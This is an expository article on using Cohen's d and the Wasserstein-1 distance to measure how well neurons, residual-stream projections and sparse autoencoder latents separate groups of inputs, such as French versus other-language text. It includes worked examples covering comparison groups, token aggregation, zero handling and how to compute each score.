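# Wasserstein-1 distance and Cohen's d as measures of how well a neural feature separates groups of inputs

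## Features, groups of inputs and the purpose of a separation score

Cohen's d and the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) are statistics for comparing two groups of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, can use them to link a part of a network to a concept. They run the network on inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, record how strongly the part responds to each input, and compute a separation score, which is any number that measures how differently the part responds to the two groups. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. W1 is the average distance that values must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. A researcher may report W1 beside Cohen's d because two groups can have the same average but quite different distributions.

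For example, a researcher might collect a few hundred French sentences (the target group) and a few hundred sentences in other languages (the comparison group). Each sentence yields one number for each part of the network under study. The researcher wants to know whether the numbers for the French sentences differ from the rest, by how much, and what such a difference would prove.

### Neurons, directions and latents

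A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

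A feature is any single number that a researcher can read out of this process, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. Some papers use the word differently. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "feature" for a property of the text itself, such as being in French. That property is better called the target, meaning the concept, class or attribute that a researcher hopes to link to a feature.

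Neurons, the hidden units of the MLP, are the most direct features to read. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function that maps most negative values to about zero. A direction is a more general feature, defined by a list of weights with one entry for each coordinate of the residual stream. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding the products gives a projection, a number that measures how far the internal state points in that direction. The simplest projection is a single coordinate of the residual stream. Some papers, including *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), also call these coordinates neurons, so a result about "neurons" may concern either MLP hidden units or residual stream coordinates.

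A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies features of another sort. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of many directions, few of them active at once. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of standard tests for SAEs, give the basic design. From an internal state x, an encoder computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the state as

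x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

Each entry of h is a latent, and the matching column of W_D is the direction the latent contributes to the sum. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the latents. The penalty makes most latents exactly zero on any token.

### The dispute over units in 2026

Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for several concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first version 2024) studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It compared 100 random SAE latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average.

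Several papers reopened the question in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model chooses a singular or a plural verb, and that this behaviour can be described as compactly with neurons as with SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

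New evidence also supports SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that about 70% of the latents in SAEs of size 4,000 had a match in all five of the larger SAEs they trained, which suggests that SAEs recover something stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report mixed results. They studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP's output, and found that many transcoder features correspond to single neurons. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably less interpretable across their whole activation range, and they did worse on narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases.

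Cohen's d and W1 need only two lists of numbers, and the calculation is the same whether the numbers come from a neuron, a projection or a latent. Neither measure therefore depends on how this dispute is resolved, but the choice of unit does affect how the numbers are distributed.

### Typical shapes of activation distributions

Many projections have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Haider and colleagues recorded the coordinates of hidden states in Llama-3.2-3B on five text-classification datasets, separately for each class of text. The average skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that equals 0 for a normal distribution, was within 0.01 of zero on every dataset. The average kurtosis, which reflects the weight of the tails and equals 3 for a normal distribution, ranged from about 3.2 to 4.0. Because left-skewed and right-skewed coordinates can cancel in an average, their check of individual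 coordinates is more informative. For at least 91% of coordinates, the cumulative distribution stayed within 0.1 of that of a normal distribution. This tolerance is loose enough that a coordinate can pass despite having a small cluster of extreme values, which is what a rare trigger would produce.

Neurons are less regular. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the states entering the attention and MLP blocks of Llama-3-8B have bell-shaped distributions, while the states inside those blocks have a sharper peak and heavier tails. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) measured neurons before the nonlinear function and found that most had the skewness and kurtosis of a normal distribution. The exceptions were universal neurons, which have a close counterpart in separately trained copies of the model. Their values were usually negative and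 occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single concept. A normal distribution therefore fits ordinary neurons better than it fits universal neurons, the kind interpretability researchers most hope to find.

In recent models, the MLPs multiply the output of the nonlinear function by a second weighted sum, so a neuron can take large values of either sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a neuron's positive and negative values respond to nearly unrelated directions in the input, so they count each such neuron as two features.

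Latents have a different distribution again, with a tall spike at zero and a long tail to the right. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents, of which 200 are active on a typical token (the upper end of the usual range), the average latent is zero on about 99.7% of tokens. Some latents are active far more often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied those that are active on more than 10% of tokens and linked many of them to information a model uses constantly, such as position in the sentence or part of speech. A latent for French would presumably show the usual spike at zero on the comparison group and a broad spread of positive values on the target group.

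### Two directions of attribution

A researcher can start with a target group of inputs and look for features that distinguish it. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) did this for ten languages. They used a corpus of the same sentences in translation, so that language is the main thing that varies. For French, they subtracted each latent's mean activation across the other languages from its mean activation on French text, then ranked all latents by the difference.

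A researcher can also start with a feature and look for its target, by scoring one latent against each candidate language and assigning it to the language with the best score. In the same study, latent 13788 in layer 10 of the model Gemma 2 2B is easy to assign because its mean activation is high on Chinese and low on the other nine languages.

The two searches can give different answers. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, Deng and colleagues found that the latent ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish. A search for French features reasonably returns such a latent, but someone who wants to know what the latent responds to would have to weigh French against Spanish, and perhaps against a broader target, such as Romance languages, that was not among the candidates. Both searches also always produce a top result, whether a latent for French or a language for a given latent,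 even where there is no real link.

### Reasons to report two scores

A plain difference in means, like the one Deng and colleagues used, favors features with large activations. A latent whose activations run into the hundreds can outrank one that separates the groups far more cleanly at values below 1. Cohen's d corrects for scale by dividing the difference in means by the spread of the activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks latents by Cohen's d between reasoning text and other text and keeps the top 100, whose average score ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 depending on the model, layer and dataset. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, multiplies Cohen's d by how often the feature is active.

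Cohen's d compares means, so it misses differences between groups whose means are equal. Suppose a feature is 1 on every sentence in the comparison group, 0 on half of the French sentences and 2 on the other half. Both means are 1, so Cohen's d is 0. W1 is 1, because every French value would have to move by 1 to match the comparison group. A neuron that goes strongly positive on some French passages and strongly negative on others could produce such a pattern. *Two-sample inference for sequence-derived feature distributions from deep sequencing data* (2026) makes the same point with toy data from genetics, where a Wasserstein-based comparison can detect a difference that a comparison of means misses.

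Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to neural networks in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They plotted activations by concept and found that some features respond to several concepts in clearly distinct ranges, a difference that may not show in averages or on-or-off counts. They therefore used another whole-distribution measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, on both a model's own coordinates and SAE latents.

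This argument supports comparing whole distributions, but not W1 in particular. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance between sets of hidden states to decide which parts of a model's reasoning deserve credit during training. The Wasserstein version did best, but two other measures that compare whole sets of states did nearly as well. A version that compared only the angle between the means made training worse. That version also discarded magnitude, so its failure is little evidence about Cohen's d.

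W1 also has a limitation, because it is never negative and so does not show which group has the higher activations. *CLIP-QDA* (2023) uses a measure closely related to W1 to score how well an attribute separates two classes of images, and it restores this information by giving the score the sign of the difference between the means. No published benchmark appears to have applied both Cohen's d and W1 to the same set of network features, so the case for using them together rests on their mathematics and on studies of similar scores.

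### Three claims that a high score may seem to support

Suppose a feature scores high for French on both measures. The narrowest claim is that the feature separates the two samples of text being compared. The scores measure this directly, and the main possibility left to rule out is that the separation arose by chance.

A larger claim is that the feature follows the concept, so that it would respond to French in new text and not to anything else. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of data points and define three increasingly strong levels of match between a person's concept and a network's, called detection, separation and approximation. A feature can separate inputs very well and still match the concept poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that pick out 1,500 two-word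 phrases and scored them by AUC, the chance that a random input with the phrase activates the feature more than a random input without it. Neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1. However, the text that activated the chosen feature most strongly was the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in the Pythia family of language models that are active on French and largely inactive on other languages. Such a neuron also fires on French names in non-French text. Whether that counts as a failure to respond only to French depends on the definition of "French", and the researchers concede that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to one thing only.

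The strongest claim is that the model uses the feature, so that changing its activation would change the output. Scores computed from recorded activations cannot establish this, because a feature may carry information that no later part of the network uses. Testing the claim requires an intervention, and the result can differ between models even for neurons found in the same way. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one French neuron at zero in each of two models, prediction error on French text rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion.

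## Choosing the groups and reducing each input to one number

To compute either score, a researcher must first turn each group of inputs into a list of numbers. In the French example, this means deciding which texts to compare with the French ones, what counts as one observation, and how to combine a feature's activations across the tokens of a text. These decisions can change both scores by a factor of ten or more.

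### Comparison groups

Random text is the easiest comparison group to obtain, but a weak one. It may differ from the French sentences in topic and format as well as language, and a feature that responds to any of these differences can score well. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) used a purer form of random text, sequences of random tokens about as long as the sentences they were compared with. It took 100 sentences in each of five languages and kept the latents of Llama 3.1 8B that fired on every sentence. Nearly all of these also fired on every random sequence, apparently because they respond to things like punctuation and whitespace. Removing them typically left fewer than five latents per language.

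Comparing against random tokens exposes features that fire on almost anything. In principle, it cannot distinguish a latent for French from one for Romance languages or for coherent prose, because random sequences contain neither Romance languages nor coherent prose. Wong and colleagues had to check this separately, and found that each language's strongest latent stayed near zero on the other four.

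Matched text differs as little as possible from the target group except in the target concept. When the target is a language, translations like those in Deng and colleagues' corpus can be used. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents find the latent for a given concept, adds near misses, such as English text about Portuguese when the target is text in Portuguese. One agent looking for a cat latent found a candidate that reached 32.92 on sentences about cats. The agent then tested it on "Copycat killer", where it reached 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", where it reached 24.54, which showed that the latent was responding to the letters "cat". A random comparison group would probably contain too few such phrases to noticeably lower either the Wasserstein-1 distance or Cohen's d.

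The third option is to pool all the other targets, as Deng and colleagues did when they gave the nine other languages equal weight. Suppose the target is French and a latent is 10 on every French and Spanish text and 0 on everything else. The mean of the pooled group is 10/9, or about 1.1, so the difference in means and W1 are both 8.9. Cohen's d, which also depends on the relative sizes of the groups, is 4.0 when they are equal. These scores are high even though the latent doesn't separate French from Spanish at all, because it fully separates French from the other eight languages in the pool. It therefore helps to report the score against the nearest alternative too.

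### Texts as the unit of analysis

A hundred French sentences of 64 tokens each yield 6,400 activations, but these are not independent observations. Tokens in the same text share a topic and an author, and attention passes information between them. Deng and colleagues demonstrated this effect of attention by replacing the final noun in sentences with its translation. A Spanish opening raised the activation of Spanish latents on French and Korean nouns, and lowered the activation of French latents on French nouns. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, took their comparison tokens only from inputs that lacked the concept, because other tokens in an input that has the concept may have picked up some of the signal.

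The unit of observation also changes Cohen's d. Suppose that French raises a feature's activation by 0.5 on average, that texts differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that tokens vary around their text's average with a standard deviation of 1. With tokens as observations, d is 0.5/√(0.2² + 1²), or 0.49. With the mean of each 64-token text as the observation, most of the token-level variation averages out, and d is 0.5/√(0.2² + 1²/64), or 2.1. W1 is 0.5 either way, because French shifts the distribution by 0.5 without changing its shape, but standardized W1 rises with d. Both values of d are correct, but interpreting either one requires knowing the unit.

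Treating tokens as independent also makes the result look too certain. In this example, it gives a standard error of 0.013 for the French mean, when the correct figure is 0.024. Longer texts would barely reduce the correct figure, which cannot fall below 0.02 with 100 texts, however many tokens each contains. The text is therefore usually the right sampling unit. If the inputs include translations of the same sentence, the right unit is the sentence together with all its translations, because they share their content.

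Geneticists face the same problem because cells are grouped by person, just as tokens are grouped by text. *BSDE* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) simulated 3,000 genes in groups of 5 to 20 people, with 20 to 400 cells per person. Only two of the methods it compared kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%. Both treated the person as the unit of analysis, but so did several methods that exceeded 5%, possibly because their assumptions about the distribution were wrong.

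Of the two successful methods, the one that reduced each person to a single number detected almost none of the real differences, while Zhang and Guo's own method detected far more. Their method keeps each person's whole distribution, averages these into one distribution per group, and measures the distance between the groups with W2, a relative of W1 that squares the distances moved. It averages percentile by percentile, so a group's median is the average of its members' medians. A researcher could do the same with the tokens of each text. This would suit a feature whose activations are more spread out within the texts of one group than within those of the other, a difference that a single number per text can easily miss.

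### Combining the tokens of a text

Most studies reduce each text to one number. The common choices are the maximum activation, the mean activation, the activation on the last token, and the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The last token is a natural choice in models that process text from left to right, because only its activation can depend on the entire text.

The maximum and the mean can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a feature separates the groups. For example, in texts of 64 tokens, a projection might have a background level of 0 in half the texts of each group and 4 in the other half, with one token in each French text 8 above the background. The maximum is then 8 or 12 for French texts and 0 or 4 for the rest, so W1 is 8 and Cohen's d is 4. The mean is 0.125 or 4.125 for French texts and 0 or 4 for the rest, so W1 is 0.125 and d is 0.06, and anyone who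 looked only at the mean would discard the feature.

The result is different for a latent that is exactly 0 on all the other tokens, because each text's mean is then its maximum divided by 64. Using the mean instead of the maximum divides both W1 and the pooled standard deviation by 64, so Cohen's d and standardized W1 stay the same. Variation in the background activations makes the mean separate the groups less well, but latents have little of it.

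The maximum tends to grow with the length of the text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses the maximum partly to reduce sensitivity to length. That is reasonable if the alternative is a sum, which grows with every active token, but each extra token still adds another chance of a high value. If a latent has an independent 1% chance of firing by accident on each token, it fires at least once in 47% of 64-token texts and in 92% of 256-token texts. Comparing long French texts with short English ones would therefore produce a gap from length alone. Cutting all texts to the same length prevents this.

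A single odd token can also distort the maximum. Tan and colleagues describe a latent for Portuguese that jumped to 5.56 on one Portuguese loanword in a comparison text. Scoring each text by its maximum gave an AUC of 0.969. They preferred to average the three highest token values in each text, leaving out special tokens such as the marker that opens a text, and this raised the AUC to 1.000. The evidence is thin because, with 8 target texts and 12 comparison texts, the improvement amounts to three pairs out of 96. Averaging the top three is still sensible if the concept normally shows up on more than one or two tokens.

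Counting the weaker activations as well helps in some tasks. In *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses latents as search terms for documents, summing over tokens worked slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum. Averaging can destroy information about timing. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, feeding a robot policy an SAE reconstruction based on the mean of 50 action tokens cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, apparently because the mean no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it. A second policy, SmolVLA, worked equally well with or without averaging.

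### Concept signals in the upper tail

The best evidence on this choice comes from Goldberg and colleagues. They used three image datasets and three text datasets with labels that mark where a concept appears in each input. This let them compare tokens where the concept appears with tokens from inputs that lack it. For images, a token is a small patch. They ran the inputs through CLIP, Qwen3-Embedding-4B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, and projected each token's representation onto a direction for each concept.

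On images labelled by material, such as wood or glass, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept exceeded the 98th percentile of the comparison tokens, even at the best layer. Yet most images that contained the material had at least one token above that threshold. Goldberg and colleagues call these extreme tokens SuperActivators.

They then tested how well each way of combining tokens detected whether an input contained a concept. They scored detection with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. For each concept and method, they chose the layer and threshold using separate validation data.

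| Dataset | Direction, maximum | Direction, mean | Direction, last token | Latent, maximum | Latent, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Pascal (objects and parts) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
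| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The directions in the table come from linear classifiers trained on Llama's internal states. Across all models and types of direction, the maximum had the highest F1 in 47 of 48 cases. Detection was usually best when the threshold let through only the top 5–10% of tokens inside the concept. A lower threshold caught more of these tokens but also let in too many comparison tokens. The main exception was a synthetic dataset of sarcastic posts, where the maximum had the highest F1 in only one of eight cases.

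Goldberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention. They prove that, in a simplified model, an attention head that both reads and writes a concept's direction widens gaps between high-scoring tokens faster than gaps between ordinary ones. In the real models, removing such heads shrank the gap between the top 5% of tokens and the middle of the distribution more than removing random heads did in 80 of 83 concept-model pairs.

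When projections are averaged over tokens, a low score is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no link to the target. The signal may be present on only a few tokens, and averaging then obscures it with the variation in the rest.

For latents, the maximum and the mean did equally well. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty in SAE training reduces the contrast between the strongest and the moderate activations. Another possible explanation, based on the 64-token example, is that a mean loses little when most other tokens are exactly zero. The latents came from different models than the directions, so the table does not show that directions detect concepts better than latents. F1 also does not translate directly into Cohen's d or W1, because it depends only on which inputs fall above the threshold and not on how far above they fall.

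### Keeping or dropping zeros

A latent can be zero on every token of a text, and some researchers drop such texts before comparing groups. The scores then reflect only how strongly the latent fires, not how often. Suppose a latent fires on 60% of French texts and 5% of comparison texts, and its nonzero values are 3 or 5 with equal probability in both groups. With the zeros included, the means are 2.4 and 0.2, W1 is 2.2, and Cohen's d is about 1.4 for groups of equal size. Without them, the two distributions are identical and both scores are 0. Dropping the zeros also shrinks the sample, leaving 10 of every 200 comparison texts.

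How often a latent fires can be informative enough by itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) selects latents by their probability of firing in each language, and uses them to identify a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) sums each latent over a text and records only whether the total is above zero. Classifiers trained on these yes-or-no values beat classifiers trained on the model's hidden states or on word counts. But a total above zero means only that the latent fired at least once, or equivalently that its maximum is above zero, so this measure depends on text length just as the maximum does.

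How strongly a feature activates also matters. Tan and colleagues compared two latents that both separated Portuguese perfectly (AUC 1.000). On three sample sentences, one had activations of roughly 3.5 to 10 and the other roughly 14 to 19, and the weaker one ranked far lower among all the latents active on Portuguese text.

The clearest solution is to report both how often a latent fires and how strongly it fires when active. *Fast identification of differential distributions in single-cell RNA-sequencing data with waddR* (Schefzik, Flesch and Goncalves, 2021) takes this approach to gene activity, which also has many zeros. It tests whether the share of zeros differs between two conditions, uses W2 to test separately whether the non-zero values differ, and then combines the two results. For a latent, the equivalent is to report the share of texts in each group on which it fires, the scores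 with zeros included, and the scores on active texts only.

It also matters when the researcher drops zeros. If inactive tokens are dropped before averaging, the mean for a text with only one active token equals its maximum. Projections are almost never exactly zero, so the researcher has to set a threshold to define "active" for them.

### Details needed to reproduce a score

A published separation score should come with:

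- the model, the layer and the exact feature, including whether the value of a neuron is from before or after its nonlinear function
- the source of both groups, how closely they match, and the weight of each target in a pooled comparison group
- the sampling unit, the number of units in each group, and any pairing between them
- text lengths, any truncation, and the treatment of special tokens
- the rule for combining tokens, and any threshold for counting a feature as active
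- whether zeros were kept, and if not, the stage at which they were dropped
- whether the texts that produced the score also helped to choose the feature, layer or threshold

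## Computing both scores on the same data

Suppose a latent's maximum activation is 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6 on five French texts, and 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 on five texts in other languages. With one number per text, both scores can be calculated by hand in a few lines, though a real study would need far more texts.

### Cohen's d

Cohen's d is the target mean minus the comparison mean, divided by the pooled standard deviation:

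d = (x̄_T − x̄_C) / s_p

s_p = √( [(n_T − 1)s_T² + (n_C − 1)s_C²] / (n_T + n_C − 2) )

Here x̄ is a group's mean, s² is its variance, and n is its number of texts. T and C stand for the target and comparison groups. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses this formula.

In the example, the means are 2.4 and 0.4, so the gap is 2.0. The squared distances from each group's own mean add up to 27.2 for the French texts and 1.2 for the others. Dividing the total, 28.4, by 8 gives a pooled variance of 3.55. The pooled standard deviation is therefore 1.88, and d is 2.0/1.88, or 1.06. Some authors instead divide the total by the number of texts, here 10, which raises d to 1.19. With hundreds of texts, the two versions are almost identical.

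The relative sizes of the groups can affect d much more. Suppose the comparison group had 50 texts with the same mix of values, three zeros for every two ones. The means would not change, but the pooled variance would come mostly from the comparison group, whose values vary less, and d would rise to 2.33. A researcher who compares scores across targets with different numbers of texts can avoid this by averaging the two variances with equal weight, which keeps d at about 1.07.

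The pooled standard deviation can also be zero. If a latent never fires in either group, d is 0/0. If it is exactly 5 on every French text and 0 on every other text, the spread within each group is again zero and d is infinite. W1 is 0 for the first latent and 5 for the second. Code that silently drops undefined or infinite values of d would discard latents that separate the groups perfectly along with dead ones.

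For matched inputs, such as sentences and their translations, d can also be calculated by dividing the mean difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, argues that a measure of this kind is the best summary for some questions about change within individuals. The value of this version depends on how closely activations vary together within pairs. If the ten texts were five translated pairs in the order listed, it would be 0.94. If the two texts with activation 1 were instead paired with the two French texts with zero activation, it would be 0.65. The ordinary d is 1.06 in both cases, so a study of translations has to state which version it used.

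### Hedges' g and Glass's delta

In small samples, Cohen's d tends to overstate the true difference. The pooled standard deviation is itself an estimate, and an estimate that is too low inflates d by more than an equally large error in the other direction shrinks it. Hedges' g corrects for this. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* gives the usual approximation, in which N is the total number of observations:

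g = d × (1 − 3/(4N − 9))

With ten texts the factor is 28/31, or 0.90, so g is 0.96. *PERMUTOOLS*, which describes a statistical testing package, puts the bias at up to about 4% for samples of fewer than 50. That matches the formula for a total of about 20 texts, but for a total of 10 the formula gives nearly 10%. With 200 texts in each group, the bias is 0.2%. The correction assumes normally distributed data, so it is less accurate for latents than for most projections.

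Replacing Cohen's d with Hedges' g also can't change the ranking of features scored on the same texts, because they all have the same N and the correction multiplies every d by the same factor. The correction matters when someone reports an effect size from a small sample or compares results from studies of different sizes.

Glass's delta makes a bigger change, because it divides the difference in means by the standard deviation of the comparison group alone. *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* explains that if a treatment in a medical trial changes how much patients vary, that change should not affect the measured size of the effect. The pooled version assumes the two groups have similar spreads.

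Latents often violate that assumption. In the example, the standard deviation is 2.61 on French texts and 0.55 on the others, so Glass's delta is 2.0/0.55, or 3.65. This measure is useful to a researcher who wants to know how unusual the French activations are relative to ordinary text.

Delta becomes unstable for the latents that look most promising. Suppose the average French activation is 2.4 and the latent is inactive on all but one of 200 comparison texts. If its activation on that text is 1, delta is about 34, but if it is 2, delta is about 17. If the latent were inactive on all 200, delta would be infinite. The pooled version is usually the safer default, though reporting both standard deviations lets readers calculate either.

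### The labels small, medium and large

Many papers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced these labels to help researchers plan studies. To calculate how many participants a study needs, a researcher must first guess the size of the effect. Cohen's *A Power Primer* gives "conventional values" for this guess and lists the sample sizes needed to detect effects of each size with 80% probability.

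Cohen warned that "small", "medium" and "large" are relative to the field and even to the research method, and recommended his numbers only where there was no better basis for an estimate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses them as category boundaries, although nothing about them is specific to neural networks. It inserts a few tokens into ordinary text and measures how much each latent's activation rises. If the result is statistically significant, a latent counts as "token-driven" when d is at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 up to 0.8, and "weakly token-driven" from 0.2 up to 0.5. Fixed cutoffs make the categories easy to reproduce, but they put a latent at 0.79 and one at 0.81 in different categories even though the two behave almost identically.

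The labels can also make a feature sound like a better detector than it is. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of only 0.71, a d of 0.5 to 0.64, and a d of 0.2 to 0.56. A feature that doesn't separate the groups at all has an AUC of 0.5.

A feature's d is more informative when compared with the d values of all the other features in the same layer, computed on the same two groups. If hundreds of latents exceed 0.8 for French, a latent with a d of 0.9 is not unusual, even though Cohen's convention labels it "large".

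### Three definitions of the Wasserstein-1 distance

Computer scientists often call W1 the earth mover's distance, and statisticians sometimes call it the Mallows distance or the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. W1 has three definitions that always give the same number for one-dimensional data.

The first involves moving weight. Give each group a total weight of 1, shared equally among its texts, so that each value in the example weighs 0.2. A transport plan specifies how much weight to move from each target value to each comparison value. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

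W1 = min Σ w_ij |x_i − y_j|

Here w_ij is the weight moved from target value x_i to comparison value y_j. The plan must move all the weight from every target value and give each comparison value exactly the weight assigned to it.

One plan matches the ten activations in sorted order: 0 to 0, 0 to 0, 2 to 0, 4 to 1 and 6 to 1. The distances are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 5, which sum to 10. Each has a weight of 0.2, so the weighted sum is 2.0. Matching one of the French zeros to 1 and the 4 to 0 instead would raise it to 2.4.

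No plan has a lower cost than the sorted one. Nguyen (2025) proves this in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* with a swapping argument. If a plan sends the lower of two target values to the higher of two comparison values, and the higher to the lower, exchanging their destinations never raises the cost. Repeating these exchanges turns any plan into the sorted one. Nguyen's proof covers costs such as the squared distance, for which each exchange strictly lowers the cost. With plain distance, an exchange can also leave the cost unchanged, so several plans may have the lowest cost. In the example, sending 2 to 1 and 4 to 0 also gives a cost of 2.0.

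The second definition uses the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the share of a group's activations at or below each value. W1 is the area between the two groups' CDFs:

W1 = ∫ |F_T(x) − F_C(x)| dx

The CDFs are flat between observed values, so the area is a sum of rectangles.

| Activation range | French share at or below | Other share at or below | Gap | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
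| 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The areas add up to 2.0, as before.

The third definition compares quantiles, the values below which given shares of a group fall. It takes the gap between the two medians, the two 90th percentiles and every other matching pair, and averages them:

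W1 = ∫₀¹ |F_T⁻¹(t) − F_C⁻¹(t)| dt

When the groups are the same size, W1 is the average gap between sorted pairs, so the individual gaps show how much each pair contributes. In the example, the strongest French text contributes 5 of the 10 units and the two weakest contribute none. A plot of the gaps would show whether a high W1 reflects a general shift or a few extreme texts.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) proves that all three definitions agree. The last two agree because they measure the same area between two curves, one by cutting it into vertical strips and the other into horizontal strips.

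*On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) describes W1 as measuring "horizontal" differences between distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another common way to compare two samples, uses the largest vertical gap between the CDFs, which is 0.6 in the example. Changing the strongest French activation from 6 to 60 would leave that gap at 0.6 but raise W1 from 2.0 to 12.8.

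W1 uses the pairing that gives the smallest average absolute difference in feature values, which may differ from any pairing already in the data. If each French text were a translation of one of the non-French texts, W1 might still pair it with a different text. The average absolute difference between true translations is therefore at least as large as W1.

### The algorithm and unequal group sizes

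For groups of equal size, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average absolute difference between values at the same position in the two sorted lists. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) gives this formula as a special case of the quantile definition.

When the groups differ in size, the two sorted lists have to be merged, because each text in the smaller group carries more weight. Suppose one of the comparison texts with an activation of 1 is a duplicate and is removed, leaving 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each French text still weighs 0.2, but each comparison text now weighs 0.25. The algorithm starts with the lowest activation in each group and moves as much weight as it can between those two texts. When a text's weight is used up, the algorithm goes on to the next text in that group.

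| From French value | To comparison value | Weight moved | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0 (first) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (second) | 0 (first) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (second) | 0 (second) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 (second) | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 (third) | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 (third) | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 |

The moves add up to a total distance of 2.15. *Flow-based Alignment Approaches for Probability Measures in Different Spaces* (2019) gives the same procedure as pseudocode, which adds to the total with each move. Nguyen notes that groups of n and m values need at most n + m − 1 moves, which is 8 here. The procedure works without discarding texts from the larger group to make the sizes match.

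Sorting takes most of the time in computing the Wasserstein-1 distance, because it needs on the order of n log n steps for n values, while the merge needs only one pass through each list. For 65,000 latents and two groups of 200 texts, sorting takes about 200 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds. Cohen's d is faster because it needs no sorting, but the difference is unimportant at this scale.

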